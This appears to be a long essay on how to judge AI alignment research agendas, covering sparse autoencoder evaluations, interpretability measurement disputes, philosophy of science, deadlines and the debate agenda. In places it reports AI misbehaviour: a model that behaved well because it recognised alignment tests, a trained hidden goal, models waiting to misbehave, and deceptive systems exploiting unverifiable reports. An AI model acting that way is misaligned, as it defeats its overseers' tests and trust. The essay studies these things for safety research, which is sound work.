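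Korznikov and colleagues criticise how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, and say explicitly that they are not judging the method itself. A high score on these evaluations is weak evidence of success if an autoencoder that has learned much less can score nearly as well. A new design that clearly beat the random versions would have stronger evidence in its favour.

### Where sparse autoencoders help

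Sparse autoencoders have done better when researchers did not know what to look for. In an early version of DeepMind's test, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts detected question marks. The harmless dataset contained questions and the harmful one only instructions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. The team removed such accidental differences before running its final test. Removing them also helped the dense probe, so the comparison may slightly understate what autoencoders contributed.

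Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults in other people's data. In one dataset, text written by an AI system tended to end with a full stop and human text with a space. In a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, they used a latent to find mislabelled sentences, and about a quarter of the dataset's labels differed from those given by a panel of three language models. The researchers later used ordinary probes to find the same faults. Kantamneni and Engels still thought that autoencoders made the work considerably easier, and that the probes would miss an accidental pattern that was only the second or third most important in the data.

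Researchers have also used sparse autoencoders to make discoveries about models themselves. Google DeepMind describes a project on why models make things up, in which researchers came across latents that seemed to be active when a model recognised a person or thing it had facts about. Changing these latents could make the model invent an answer instead of saying it didn't know, or say it didn't know the answer to a simple question. In another experiment, one group trained a model to have a hidden goal and other researchers tried to discover it. Sparse autoencoders helped them, but so did searching the training data for text with relevant meanings. The DeepMind team doubts that this would work as well in a real case, because the training data in this experiment included obviously suspicious documents.

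More recently, *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used latents to compare large collections of text. The method found larger differences between models' answers than language models given the same task did, and it cost between an eighth and a half as much. It also found trigger phrases that one model had learned from its training data.

The evidence is more mixed for tasks where people already know what they want to detect. *Rakuten SAE Probes for PII Detection*, from Goodfire, a company that develops sparse autoencoders, argues that earlier tests may have underestimated them by using clean labels and data that changed little. This describes the two main negative studies poorly, since DeepMind's used new kinds of prompt and Kantamneni's included both corrupted labels and changed text. The DeepMind team accepts that the sparse autoencoder did better overall on Goodfire's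 task, which was detecting personal information, but notes that it did worse on English-only data.

After this work, the team thought that autoencoders were a powerful tool for discovering the unexpected, but that building a dataset would usually work better for answering a specific question. Discovery is harder to score than classification because nobody knows how many things there were to find. A few striking discoveries therefore don't show whether a tool finds most of what matters or very little of it.

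### Whether the test was about autoencoders at all

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who had worked on the hidden-goal experiment, objected to DeepMind's interpretation in a comment on its post. Even if an autoencoder split all of a model's activity perfectly into concepts that people understand, a sparse probe on those concepts might do no better on new prompts than a dense one. That depends on whether classifiers in general are more reliable when they use only a few sensible concepts. Marks therefore thought the result showed a limit of interpretability on this task, where he had seen little reason to expect it to help, rather than a limit of sparse autoencoders.

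One of the DeepMind researchers replied that the team had changed its view because of several failed applications and known flaws in autoencoders, and that this test was only one factor. He would have been satisfied if the sparse probes had come close to the dense one, but the gap was major, so he thought the autoencoders had failed to find the right concepts. But Smith and colleagues had admitted they were less sure than before that even an ideal autoencoder should win.

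Marks is right that the sparse probes could have lost for more than one reason, but his argument doesn't cover the probes that the team trained on the decoder's reconstruction of the activations. Those probes were dense, so they didn't depend on the claim about a few sensible concepts, yet they still lost 0.04–0.05 in accuracy on new kinds of prompt. That loss is a limit of the autoencoders, although it is too small on its own to show that they have failed.

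Marks's objection also protects the agenda less than it may seem to, because he thinks people should usually lower their estimate of interpretability as a whole when an ordinary method does a job better. He counts a linear probe as ordinary when people use it only to classify and never examine what it has learned. On his reading, DeepMind's result is weaker evidence against autoencoders in particular and stronger evidence against interpretability as a whole. He also accepted that people had good reason to change their minds if they had hoped autoencoders would provide a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts.

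Marks proposed a different test, in which people read the latents' labels and remove the latents a classifier should not use. He had done this with a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies, removing its reliance on gender without any examples labelled by gender. Someone later found that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. This made Marks less confident that his method would work on harder cases, but he still thought few other methods could be tried on them at all.

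### The dispute over measurement

In December 2025 the argument widened to how researchers should judge mechanistic interpretability as a whole. Google DeepMind's team announced that it had given up the aim of completely reverse engineering neural networks and would judge its work by proxy tasks. Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI but was giving his personal opinion, defended the older aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Both sides believe that researchers need regular evidence from experiments to avoid fooling themselves. They disagree on what should count as evidence, and several other disagreements underlie this one.

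They differ first on how much understanding people need. Nanda's team thinks that partial understanding is often enough. Its main example is a test of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which appeared never to misbehave in a set of alignment tests but had also become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a pattern associated with this recognition from the model's internal activations, it misbehaved in about 8% of cases. They got the best pattern from a single pair of contrasting prompts, not from a sparse autoencoder, and did not need to know in detail how the model worked.

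Gao compares such methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a little information, and the overall picture can mislead. Full understanding would be like using a debugger, which shows the program's state directly and can reveal mistaken assumptions the programmer was unaware of. This matters most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, as when a model behaves well either because it is trustworthy or because it is waiting for an opportunity to misbehave.

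A critic in the comments replied that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind. The critic added that answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out relevant structure everywhere else in the network, and saw little reason to call Gao's approach ambitious rather than pragmatic if Gao would settle for explanations that are much more reliable than today's.

The two sides also disagree about what future systems will be like. The DeepMind team thinks the first truly dangerous systems will probably be fairly similar to current language models, so it considers tasks on current models informative. It also wants its work to produce benefits within about ten years. Gao expects very different systems and wants knowledge that will still apply to them. He argues that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.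 The DeepMind team answers that it is hard to predict which insights will transfer, and that much of what interpretability researchers have learned has not transferred well.

The central disagreement is whether understanding has good measures of its own. Nanda's team says ambitious reverse engineering should have to show results on tasks, like any other approach. Gao proposes two kinds of internal measure. For a single concept, researchers can write an explanation of when it is active, replace its real values with those the explanation predicts, and see whether the model still performs well. For a circuit, they can check whether it is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour by altering everything their explanation treats as irrelevant.

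Gao cites much simpler circuits as evidence of progress. In 2022 researchers explained how a small language model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Their circuit had more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, for a total of over 1,500 channels. Gao's group can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. The group also uses a slightly stricter test. The model must still show the behaviour when researchers replace everything outside the circuit with its average value over all kinds of training text, instead of its average over examples of that one task.

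Gao says that every existing technique scores "precisely zero" on the strictest measures researchers can think of. He takes this as a sign that the field has demanding standards and plenty of room to improve. For now, researchers have to use weaker measures and try to make them stricter over time.

The disagreement is narrower than the two titles suggest. Nanda's team accepts correctly predicting an intervention's effect on a model as a proxy task, and Gao's circuit tests rely on interventions. But the team also wants results that make sense without reference to interpretability's own concepts, in settings that resemble powerful future systems. A circuit in a small, specially trained model would not usually qualify. The disagreement depends mainly on whether success on such models makes success more likely on the models that matter. Gao thinks it does, because researchers who fully understood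 a small model would learn how to understand a larger one.

### How each kind of measure can mislead

Proxy tasks are vulnerable to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people target it. Suppose researchers test lie detectors on 100 lies by a model that admits to 90 of them in its written reasoning. Detector A catches every admitted lie and no others, for a score of 90. Detector B catches 81 of the admitted lies and five of the other ten, for a score of 86. Researchers who select for the score will choose A. If a more careful model later admits to only 20 lies in 100, A will catch 20 and B, at the same rates, will catch 58.

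The Sonnet 4.5 case shows that this can happen in practice. The alignment tests were a stand-in for good behaviour in real use, and the model scored perfectly when it learned to recognise them. The repair could also mislead, because the pattern researchers subtracted might have contained something related to misbehaviour. Subtracting it could then have caused the misbehaviour it seemed to uncover. The DeepMind team doubts this but says researchers need to check for it.

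The team's main safeguard is to ask whether success on a task would change their minds about progress towards the goal, and to replace the task if it would not. They also advise researchers to look regularly for ways in which success on the task could fail to reflect progress towards the goal. This is sensible, but it depends on researchers foreseeing these cases before they matter, which is hardest for systems that do not exist yet.

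Proxy tasks can also narrow research too early. Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic did the work on Sonnet 4.5, finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not very helpful before that. On one project, his team spent a month or two on the vague question of what a chatbot's "assistant" character is before it arrived at something testable. Nanda's team agrees that starting with a proxy task might have produced nothing. It thinks Lindsey's group can explore more freely because it has unusually good judgment and early access to new models, but it recommends that most others limit exploration to a fixed period, ideally about two weeks.

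Internal measures have the opposite weakness, because researchers within the agenda choose them and can pick ones that make their methods look good. Reconstruction error was a reasonable choice in 2023, but years of competition on it would have rewarded designs that reconstructed activations well, whether or not they found the right concepts. The comparison between circuits could also favor Gao's approach. The 2022 circuit came from an ordinary model, whereas his group trains new models to have few connections, so their circuits are simpler partly because of that training. Gao acknowledges that this makes the comparison harder, but guesses that researchers could extend the method to existing models.

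A measure on which every method scores zero can't exaggerate progress, but it also can't show which of two methods is better or whether this year's work improved on last year's. Weaker measures can make those comparisons, but they need baselines of their own. For circuits, researchers could choose the parts by a cruder method, then check how small the resulting circuit is and how well it does on the test. Gao also notes that a circuit that passes a stricter test may look no more impressive than an older one that passed an easier test, so researchers have little incentive to do the extra work unless their colleagues value it.

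### What the results of 2026 have added

The random baselines of 2026 support the DeepMind team's distrust of internal measures, because they cast doubt on scores for interpretability and fact editing as well as reconstruction. They are also a reason for caution about proxy tasks. Identifying a concept from one latent is close to the kind of task the team recommends, and an autoencoder with random directions did it about as well as a trained one. Korznikov and colleagues did not apply Gao's stricter tests, and Gao could reasonably take their results as further evidence that the field needs the stricter internal measures he had already called for.

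Using latents to compare collections of text fits what Nanda's team had said about discovery. The team had also never abandoned sparse autoencoders. It announced Gemma Scope 2, the successor to its public collection of them, later in the same month as its new strategy.

A discouraging sign for the ambitious aim came in January 2026 with *AlgZoo*, a collection of models that remained uninterpreted despite having fewer than 1,500 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Gao hopes for a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, a 2018 language model with about 117 million parameters. Size is not the only thing that makes a model hard to understand, and his group's specially trained models may be easier to understand than ordinary ones of the same size, but the gap suggests that researchers are still far from the strictest kind of understanding.

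It is unclear whether any of this has changed either side's mind, and each could accept it without giving up its position. The DeepMind team had already said that it would welcome a complex method from ambitious research if the method verifiably worked on an important task. Gao would count a model of useful size that scored above zero on the strictest tests as clear progress. He did not say by when he expected one, and he allowed that full understanding might not be possible.

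## Slow progress and how long to wait

Gao said what would count as success for ambitious interpretability but not when it should arrive. As with many agendas, nobody has refuted the central idea, researchers report some progress, and people disagree about whether to give it more time. Around 1970, philosophers of science had a similar argument about theories in physics and astronomy. They showed why slow progress rarely proves that an idea has failed, but the scientists they wrote about had no deadline.

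### Lakatos and Feyerabend

The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought that scientists should judge whole research programmes instead of single theories. A programme has a hard core of ideas that its members will not give up, and other assumptions that they change when a prediction fails. For example, when a planet strayed from the path that Newton's mechanics predicted, astronomers kept the mechanics and looked for another body pulling on the planet.

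Someone with enough imagination can always make such a change. Lakatos, in *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, gives the example of a thread that should break under a two-pound weight but holds. A defender of the theory could say that a hidden magnet was holding up the weight, that damp had strengthened the thread, or that the scales were wrong. One bad result therefore cannot force anyone to abandon the hard core.

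Lakatos asked instead where the changes lead. A programme is progressing as long as it keeps predicting new facts with some success. Edmond Halley, for example, used Newton's theory to predict that a comet would return decades later. A programme is degenerating if its members only explain facts after someone else has found them, or after their own predictions have failed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, one of his examples was Marxism. Marxists had expected the first socialist revolution to happen in the most industrialised society, and they devised an explanation after it happened in Russia.

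This standard describes how a programme is doing but gives no rule for when to leave it. Lakatos admitted that it is very difficult to tell when a programme has degenerated hopelessly, since one far behind its rival can still recover.

The philosopher Paul Feyerabend thought this made the standard empty. In an essay in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), he pointed out that an apparent decline may be the start of a long advance, so the standard rules nothing out unless it comes with a time limit. But whatever the limit, one can always ask why we shouldn't wait a little longer. A limit also gives the standard a milder form of the fault Lakatos saw in stricter philosophers, who would reject a theory at its first failed test.

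Feyerabend also gave reasons for keeping a theory in trouble. The theory may improve, or the experiments against it may be misleading. For example, physicists needed about 25 years to explain the anomalous results Dayton Miller got when he repeated a famous experiment on the speed of light. The sciences that a test depends on may also be less developed than the theory. Copernicus's astronomy and the telescope both arrived before anyone properly understood how people see through lenses.

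An alignment idea can likewise be proposed before the AI systems needed to test it exist, and a lack of results until then is not a sign that the idea is bad. Google DeepMind's interpretability team notes that people had theorised for years about models that behave differently when they recognise a test, but hardly anyone observed this before 2025. The team recommends waiting in some areas, such as detecting deception in models that reason in vectors instead of words. It thinks this problem is extremely important, but it is too unsure what such models will be like to study it productively.

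Lakatos replied that Feyerabend had confused judging a programme with telling people what to do. A scientist may reasonably stay with a degenerating programme, even after a rival has overtaken it, if she does not deny its poor record. Playing a risky game can be rational, he wrote, but "what is irrational is to deceive oneself about the risk". He wanted the scores of rival programmes to be public at all times. But he also thought journals should refuse papers from a degenerating programme and research foundations should refuse it money, although such decisions would always need some judgment.

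His reply gives individual scientists more freedom than their funders, and the problem is still open, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If funders follow his advice, they will end some programmes that would have recovered. If nobody acts on the standard, it seems to add nothing to letting scientists do as they like. One of Lakatos's own cases shows the risk of acting on it. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement, argued that the programme attributing group differences in IQ scores to environment was degenerating compared with its hereditarian rival. In 1987 James Flynn reported very large differences in scores between generations of the same populations, which heredity could not explain. Urbach may have been right about the record as it stood in 1974, but a funder who used it to choose between the programmes would have chosen badly.

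Lakatos's condition of an honest public record is still useful for alignment, because many agendas do not meet it. MIRI, for example, kept most of its 2017 research private, so outsiders had no public record to judge it by and could not tell whether its leaders were persisting in full knowledge of the risk or deceiving themselves.

### Accepting an idea and pursuing it

The American philosopher Larry Laudan removed some of the difficulty by separating which scientific tradition to accept from which to pursue. In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), he judged traditions by the problems they solve. He thought scientists should accept the one that has solved the most important problems and has the fewest serious difficulties left, but can reasonably pursue one that has solved far less if it is now solving problems faster than its rivals. For example, John Dalton's atomic theory explained little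 of chemistry in its first years, but it quickly made sense of the proportions in which elements combine, so a chemist could reasonably work on it before believing it.

In alignment, developers accept a method when they rely on it, for example by releasing a model because they believe debate training made it honest. A mistake could be disastrous, so they need strong evidence. Researchers who pursue debate risk only their time and their funders' money. Sparse autoencoders' poor results at detecting harmful prompts are a good reason not to rely on them for that task, but a weaker reason to stop studying them.

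A weakness of Laudan's rule for pursuit is that the rate of progress is easy to misjudge. New agendas often progress quickly because their researchers solve the easiest problems first. People can also measure the wrong thing, as when they judged sparse autoencoders by how well the autoencoders reconstructed a model's activations. Even fast progress is not enough if an agenda is still far from its goal.

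Lakatos's standard also needs to change when the aim is a working safety method instead of an explanation, because predicting new facts is no longer enough. Researchers might use the superposition hypothesis to predict many surprising things about neural networks without making any network safer. A closer equivalent of a successful prediction is a new version of a method that does something the old version could not, in a test that its designers did not build it to pass. The equivalent of degeneration would be a filter for harmful prompts that gets a special rule after each new jailbreak but never stops a jailbreak its developers have not already seen.

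Having a better rival also matters less for a safety agenda than for a scientific programme. For Lakatos, one programme eliminates another by explaining more. A safety agenda can fail even when there is nothing better, because developers may build powerful AI whether or not anyone knows how to make it safe. Timing matters more, because a method for controlling the first very powerful AI systems loses most of its value if it arrives after them, whereas a decades-long wait to check Halley's prediction did not make it less valuable.

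The development of AI sets a time limit for an alignment agenda, so philosophers and funders don't have to choose one arbitrarily. This partly answers Feyerabend's question, because at some point waiting a little longer would achieve nothing.

### Adding a deadline

Suppose an agenda has to complete four steps in order before developers can use its results. In any year its researchers have a 40% chance of completing the step they are working on, and they never complete more than one. On average they will need ten years. They have about a 62% chance of finishing within ten years, which is the chance of at least four successes in ten attempts. If the deadline is five years away, they can have only one unsuccessful year, and the chance of finishing in time falls to about 9%.

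Although the researchers are equally skilled and fast in both cases, and their idea is equally good, a funder could reasonably call their pace tolerable in the first case and a failure in the second. MIRI's leaders reasoned this way when they gave up on agent foundations in 2024.

The effect of an early delay also depends on the deadline. Suppose the researchers complete no steps in the first two years. This would happen 36% of the time even if the 40% estimate were right, so it is weak evidence that anything is wrong. Their chance of finishing is still about 41% with a ten-year deadline, but it is zero with a five-year deadline, because they have four steps left and only three years.

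So far the example has assumed that everyone knows the rate of progress. In practice, the rate is uncertain, and slow progress is evidence about it. Suppose a funder initially thinks the agenda is equally likely to be healthy, with a 40% chance of completing a step each year, or stuck, with a 5% chance. After two years without a step, the probability that it is healthy falls from 50% to about 29%. After four such years it is about 14%. As Feyerabend would have expected, the evidence doesn't suddenly become conclusive in any particular year, but the case for continuing gets weaker with each year without a step. With a ten-year deadline, the funder's estimate of the agenda's chance of success starts at about 31% and falls to 12% after two years without a step.

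The example leaves out factors that could change the result. Completing only two of the four steps may still be useful, especially if another agenda can build on them. Adding researchers might speed up the work, but doubling their number may not help with a step that depends on one difficult insight. Steps can also differ greatly in difficulty, and researchers may not know how many there are. A supporter who wants more time should therefore be able to say roughly how many steps are left and justify her estimate of how long the next one will take.

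### Forecasts that disagree

Forecasts made in 2026 give very different deadlines. In July 2026, the forecasting website Metaculus listed August 2028 as the expected date of "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives a median arrival date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) of 2050 among its experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. Both medians assume that AGI will arrive before 2100.

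Some of this spread comes from differences between the questions. The institute asked about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is not mainly physical, a higher standard than weak generality. Even so, the choice of date strongly affects whether an agenda could finish in time. If the four-step agenda began in late 2026, it could not finish by August 2028, but it would have about an 18% chance of finishing by October 2032 and more than a 99% chance by 2050.

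None of these dates is exactly the deadline for an alignment agenda. Developers may need a method well before they build the systems it is meant for, because they have to test it and adapt their training to it. The deadline could also come later than AGI if the first general systems are not yet dangerous, or if governments slow development.

Researchers should take the deadline into account when judging an agenda, even when the deadline is this uncertain. If they judge the agenda only on its scientific merits, they are assuming that the deadline is too far away to matter, which is itself a rather confident forecast.

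A funder who is unsure when powerful AI will arrive can still work out the agenda's chance of finishing by each possible deadline and weight the results by how likely she thinks each deadline is. Suppose she gives a 30% probability to a deadline in five years, 40% to ten years and 30% to twenty. The agenda's overall chance of finishing in time is then about 57%. Someone who expects powerful AI sooner, and gives these deadlines probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, would put it at 34%. Both might fund the agenda, depending on what else they could do with the money.

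For some agendas, the forecasts hardly matter. The table below gives the chance of completing four steps in time at each of three rates of progress.

| Time until the deadline | 10% chance of a step each year | 40% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | less than 0.1% | 9% | 74% |
| 10 years | 1% | 62% | more than 99% |
| 20 years | 13% | 98% | more than 99% |

The slowest agenda will probably be too late even if it has twenty years, and the fastest will probably be in time even if it has five. Only for the middle one does the outcome depend heavily on the forecast. The objection is therefore right about some agendas, but a critic or supporter has to show that the agenda in question is one of them.

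People can also reasonably give extra weight to short deadlines. Google DeepMind's team says it is uncertain when AGI will arrive, but it particularly values work that will be useful within two to five years. It thinks futures in which AGI arrives that soon are the most important to influence and among the easiest to study, since dangerous models built soon will resemble current ones more closely. This is a good reason for the team to prefer fast work but a weaker reason for everyone to do so, because if AGI takes twenty years, the field will need the slow agendas that somebody kept going.

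### The case for patience

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who formerly worked at OpenAI, objected to this way of choosing research. In a comment on the DeepMind team's post, he wrote that thinking about theories of change, impact and work that pays off in ten years steers people away from important scientific contributions, which often come from open-ended curiosity. In what he called a provocative version of the claim, he said it is "nearly impossible" to identify a theory of change in advance for the most important breakthroughs. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how mechanics or evolution would change the world before inventing the theory, while considering only plans that would work within ten years.

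Ngo thought that much of AI safety had given up on solving the fundamental problem. He later clarified that he wanted more research that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence and that, if it worked, would let people know in advance that it had worked. He distinguished this from work meant mainly to persuade politicians and company leaders, and from engineering to make models safer. Agent foundations and mechanistic interpretability were roughly the only two parts of AI safety that seemed robustly good to him.

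His examples show that a strict ten-year rule can be harmful. Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* about twenty years after he thought of natural selection. But people remember Newton and Darwin because they succeeded. Newton also spent years on alchemy, no doubt with equal curiosity. Lakatos quotes a passage that counts the philosopher's stone, which was supposed to turn base metals into gold, among the most influential untestable ideas in the history of science. Nobody believes in it now. A defender of patience has to explain how a seventeenth-century funder could have known that Newton's mechanics would succeed and his alchemy would fail.

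Newton could not have predicted what engineers would do with his mechanics, but he could eventually check whether it explained the orbits of the planets. Researchers can know that their work is making progress without knowing how it will be used. Ngo's argument is strong against people who demand that researchers predict the uses of their discoveries, but it does little to excuse an agenda whose researchers cannot show progress. It also applies less well to alignment than to pure science, because alignment researchers already have a use in mind, which is making powerful AI safe. They need at least some reason to think that a discovery would help with that and would come in time.

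Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, answered that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from the gradual approaches that Ngo distrusted. Shah listed monitoring a model's written reasoning and using AI systems to help supervise others among the methods that could make the difference between catastrophe and safety. Ngo accepted that such engineering might reduce the risk, but thought that would take luck and that the work could easily do harm. The two disagree about how safety improves. If many moderate improvements would each lower the risk, researchers have reason to prefer the ones that will be ready soonest. If only a fundamental advance would help, a quick but shallow method is worth little, and waiting may be the best choice even if the odds are poor. Shah said someone with the second view could be optimistic if they thought there was enough time to do the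 science.

Nanda's team had anticipated part of Ngo's objection. The team agreed that undirected exploration might produce the most important insights and that some fraction of the field should do it, though its members disagreed about how large that fraction should be. But the team expected too many people to choose such work anyway because they enjoy it. It also thought the hard part of research is finding out which ideas are great, rather than persevering with them.

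The team would keep its premise that work should pay off within about ten years even if AGI were twenty years away. It thinks long-term progress usually breaks down into shorter steps, and that researchers who get regular feedback make faster progress for the same effort. On this view, ten years without a checkable result is a bad sign however far away AGI is, because the researchers will have had no way to correct their mistakes.

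A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* made a more moderate case for patience, arguing that quick methods are limited. If developers use an interpretability tool to find bad behaviour and then train or select models against what it detects, they favour models whose bad behaviour the tool can't detect. Deeper understanding might let developers fix the cause instead. The commenter thought there might be enough time for this, and proposed calling an agenda "promising" if it could produce useful results with ten years of effort, plus perhaps a lot of work by AI systems. Research could then qualify even if its results look very limited today.

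The commenter and Nanda's team both mention ten years, but they differ on what researchers should have to show in the meantime. The commenter's definition has the advantage of not counting an agenda's youth against it. But almost any idea could lead somewhere in ten years, so the definition cannot distinguish between agendas unless it comes with a probability. An agenda with a 62% chance and one with a 1% chance both meet it. Supporters of both agendas would also need to say what should have happened after three years if they are right.

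### Whether AI labour makes waiting cheaper

If enough AI labour soon becomes available to do much of the research, work that would take people ten years might take far less. This could be a reason to be patient with a slow agenda, or to stop working on it now and leave it to AI systems.

Suppose, in the example with four steps, that the deadline is five years away and AI systems able to do the research arrive after four. If these systems do a year's work every three months, the agenda gets four attempts in its final year instead of one, or eight in total, and its chance of finishing rises from 9% to about 41%. But if the researchers stop now and wait for the AI systems, the agenda has only the last four attempts, all of which must succeed. The chance of that is less than 3%, so in this case the prospect of AI labour is a good reason to keep working rather than pause.

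Pausing reduces the agenda's chance of success by less if the AI systems are much faster. If they did a year's work every month, the agenda would have about a 77% chance of success if nobody worked on it for the first four years, and about 93% if people did. A funder might then prefer to spend the money elsewhere in the meantime and keep only enough people to preserve what the field already knows. Waiting does little harm to the agenda's chances only if the AI systems are very fast and arrive well before the deadline.

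AI systems that can do useful research may not arrive well before the deadline, because they could also speed up AI development. If they brought the deadline forward to three months after their own arrival, the agenda would get five attempts in total and its chance of success would be back to 9%. Its chance depends on how much time passes between the arrival of these systems and the arrival of systems too dangerous to control, and on how much of the AI labour developers devote to safety during that time.

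AI labour may also help some kinds of research more than others. Someone who uses AI systems to make a model more capable can check the result with benchmarks, or eventually with revenue. Alignment research includes questions that neither experiment nor proof clearly answers, such as whether a definition of a safe goal leaves out something important. People can often confirm a gap that an AI system finds in such a definition, but they may have no way to check a report that there are no gaps, and a deceptive system could exploit this.

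Optimists reply that normal science is full of difficult conceptual judgments and that companies have strong commercial reasons to make AI systems good at them. If so, much of alignment should be no harder to automate than biology or physics. This is plausible for experiments on existing models and for mathematics whose proofs a computer can check, but less so for the most philosophical parts of alignment, where human experts often disagree about which work is good. The prospect of AI labour is therefore a stronger reason for patience with agendas that already have good tests, such as finding small circuits, than with theoretical agendas like agent foundations, even though supporters of theoretical agendas ask for patience most often.

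### Debate as a test case

Debate is an alignment agenda meant to help people check the work of AI systems more capable than they are, so its supporters cannot simply leave such systems to finish it. It is also one of the few agendas old enough to have stalled and been revived.

After Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018, researchers at OpenAI tested it with people playing the debaters, often on physics questions. When a dishonest debater found a way to mislead the judge, the researchers changed the rules. For example, some debaters won by using vague terms and later changing what those terms meant, so the researchers introduced cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent that has seen only the earlier part of the debate. The copy does not know which meaning the opponent will need later, so its answers expose the change.

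The researchers were looking for debate rules under which honesty would win in general, and they had a theoretical account of why cross-examination should help. These were reasons to see their rule changes as more than the series of patches that a follower of Lakatos might have worried about. They then ran into the obfuscated arguments problem, in which neither debater knows where the error in a long argument lies, and they could not fix it. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes the problem.

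The original group soon dispersed. Irving had already left for DeepMind. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, where he worked on getting models to report what they know. Barnes later founded METR, which tests what AI systems can do. Someone judging the agenda in 2022 could have pointed out that its main obstacle remained and that two of its leading researchers had moved to other work. That year Parrish and colleagues published *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, whose title states its main result.

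Later experiments were more encouraging. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) had people answer questions about stories they could not read in full. These judges were right 84% of the time after a debate between two people who had read the story, compared with 74% after hearing from one person who might be arguing for the wrong answer. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) used language models as debaters. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% without a debate. Language models could not debate this well in 2018, so part of the delay was the kind Feyerabend described, in which an idea has to wait for the tools to test it.

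These experiments did not solve the obfuscated arguments problem, because a debater could usually settle a question by quoting a passage from the story. Theorists had to work on it separately. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed new rules that no longer require the honest side to find the error. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, estimates how likely each is to be true. The prover then picks one whose estimate it thinks is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

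In the earlier argument with 1,024 steps, one of them false, Bob, the estimator, can give every step a probability of 1,023/1,024 (about 99.9%) without guessing where the error is. If he treats the steps as independent, the chance that all of them are true is about 37%. Alice, the prover, must now show that he has misjudged a particular step. She doesn't know where the error is either, so having made it hard to find no longer helps her.

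The same example shows why the new rules need an assumption. Suppose that all 1,024 steps are true and Alice is honest. Bob could still assign each step a probability of 99.9% and claim that her conclusion is probably false. Each estimate would be off by only a tenth of a percentage point, too little for a judge to notice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the honest argument to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts do not greatly change the probability of its conclusion. An argument based on many overlapping clues can meet this requirement, but a long argument that depends on every step being true often doesn't.

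With this assumption, they prove that an honest debater can win using about as much computation as its opponent. This answers the 2020 objection, but only for stable arguments, and nobody knows how many of the questions that matter for safety have such arguments. Developers would also need training to produce debaters who play well and human judges to be right about the small claims at the end of a debate, and the proof does not establish either.

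Debate's return shows that an agenda's main problem may still have a solution after four and a half years without one. We can't conclude from this that waiting is usually right, because nobody wrote about the agendas that stalled in 2020 and never came back. Debate also had advantages that many stalled agendas lack. Barnes and Christiano had published a precise description of the obstacle, so outsiders could try to remove it and everyone could see how far they had succeeded. Waiting also took up little of researchers' time, because only a few people worked on the theory.

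Whether the return came soon enough depends on what is left to do. Suppose, for illustration, that debate is like the agenda in the example and that its researchers completed one of the four steps between 2020 and 2025. Even with a 40% chance of completing a step each year, they would complete at most one step in five years about a third of the time. With the same yearly chance, they would have about a 32% chance of completing the other three steps within another five years, and 83% within another ten.

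## Comparing an agenda with its alternatives

Whether a 32% chance of finishing within five years justifies the work depends on what else the same people could do. They should stay with the agenda if their best alternative has a 10% chance of producing something equally valuable in that time, but leave if it has a 50% chance, even though the agenda is the same in both cases. The agenda's opportunity cost is what they could expect to achieve in their best alternative.

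The comparison is harder when people can learn how good an option is only by working on it. They then face an explore–exploit problem, the choice between continuing with a familiar option and trying a less familiar one that may be better. Mathematicians and economists have solved simple versions of this problem exactly.

### Bandits and the Gittins index

In the standard version, a gambler can play any of several slot machines, one pull at a time. Each machine pays out at its own rate, which she can learn only by playing it. Mathematicians call this the multi-armed bandit problem, because "one-armed bandit" is slang for a slot machine. *Multi-armed restless bandits, index policies, and dynamic priority allocation* traces the problem to the design of experiments.

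Suppose a gambler can play an old slot machine that always pays 50 cents or a new one that has a 30% chance of paying $1 every time and a 70% chance of never paying. With one pull left, she should choose the old machine, because the new one would pay 30 cents on average. With two pulls left, she should still choose the old machine, which would pay $1 in total, because trying the new one first would earn her 95 cents on average. With three pulls left, she should try the new machine first, which would earn her $1.60 on average, compared with $1.50 from the old one. The more pulls she has left, the more she can gain from what the first one reveals.

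The mathematician John Gittins found a general solution in the 1970s. Its central idea, as Scully and Terenin (2025) explain in *The Gittins Index*, is to compare each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one. Imagine that the gambler could switch at any time to a guaranteed payment of g per pull. A machine's Gittins index is the value of g at which she would be indifferent between taking the guaranteed payment now and playing the machine at least once more first. If each payment is worth δ times as much as the same payment one pull earlier, the index is the g that solves

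V(g) = g / (1 − δ)

where V(g) is the expected value of playing the machine at least once more and then switching whenever that is best. The right-hand side is the value of receiving g at every pull forever.

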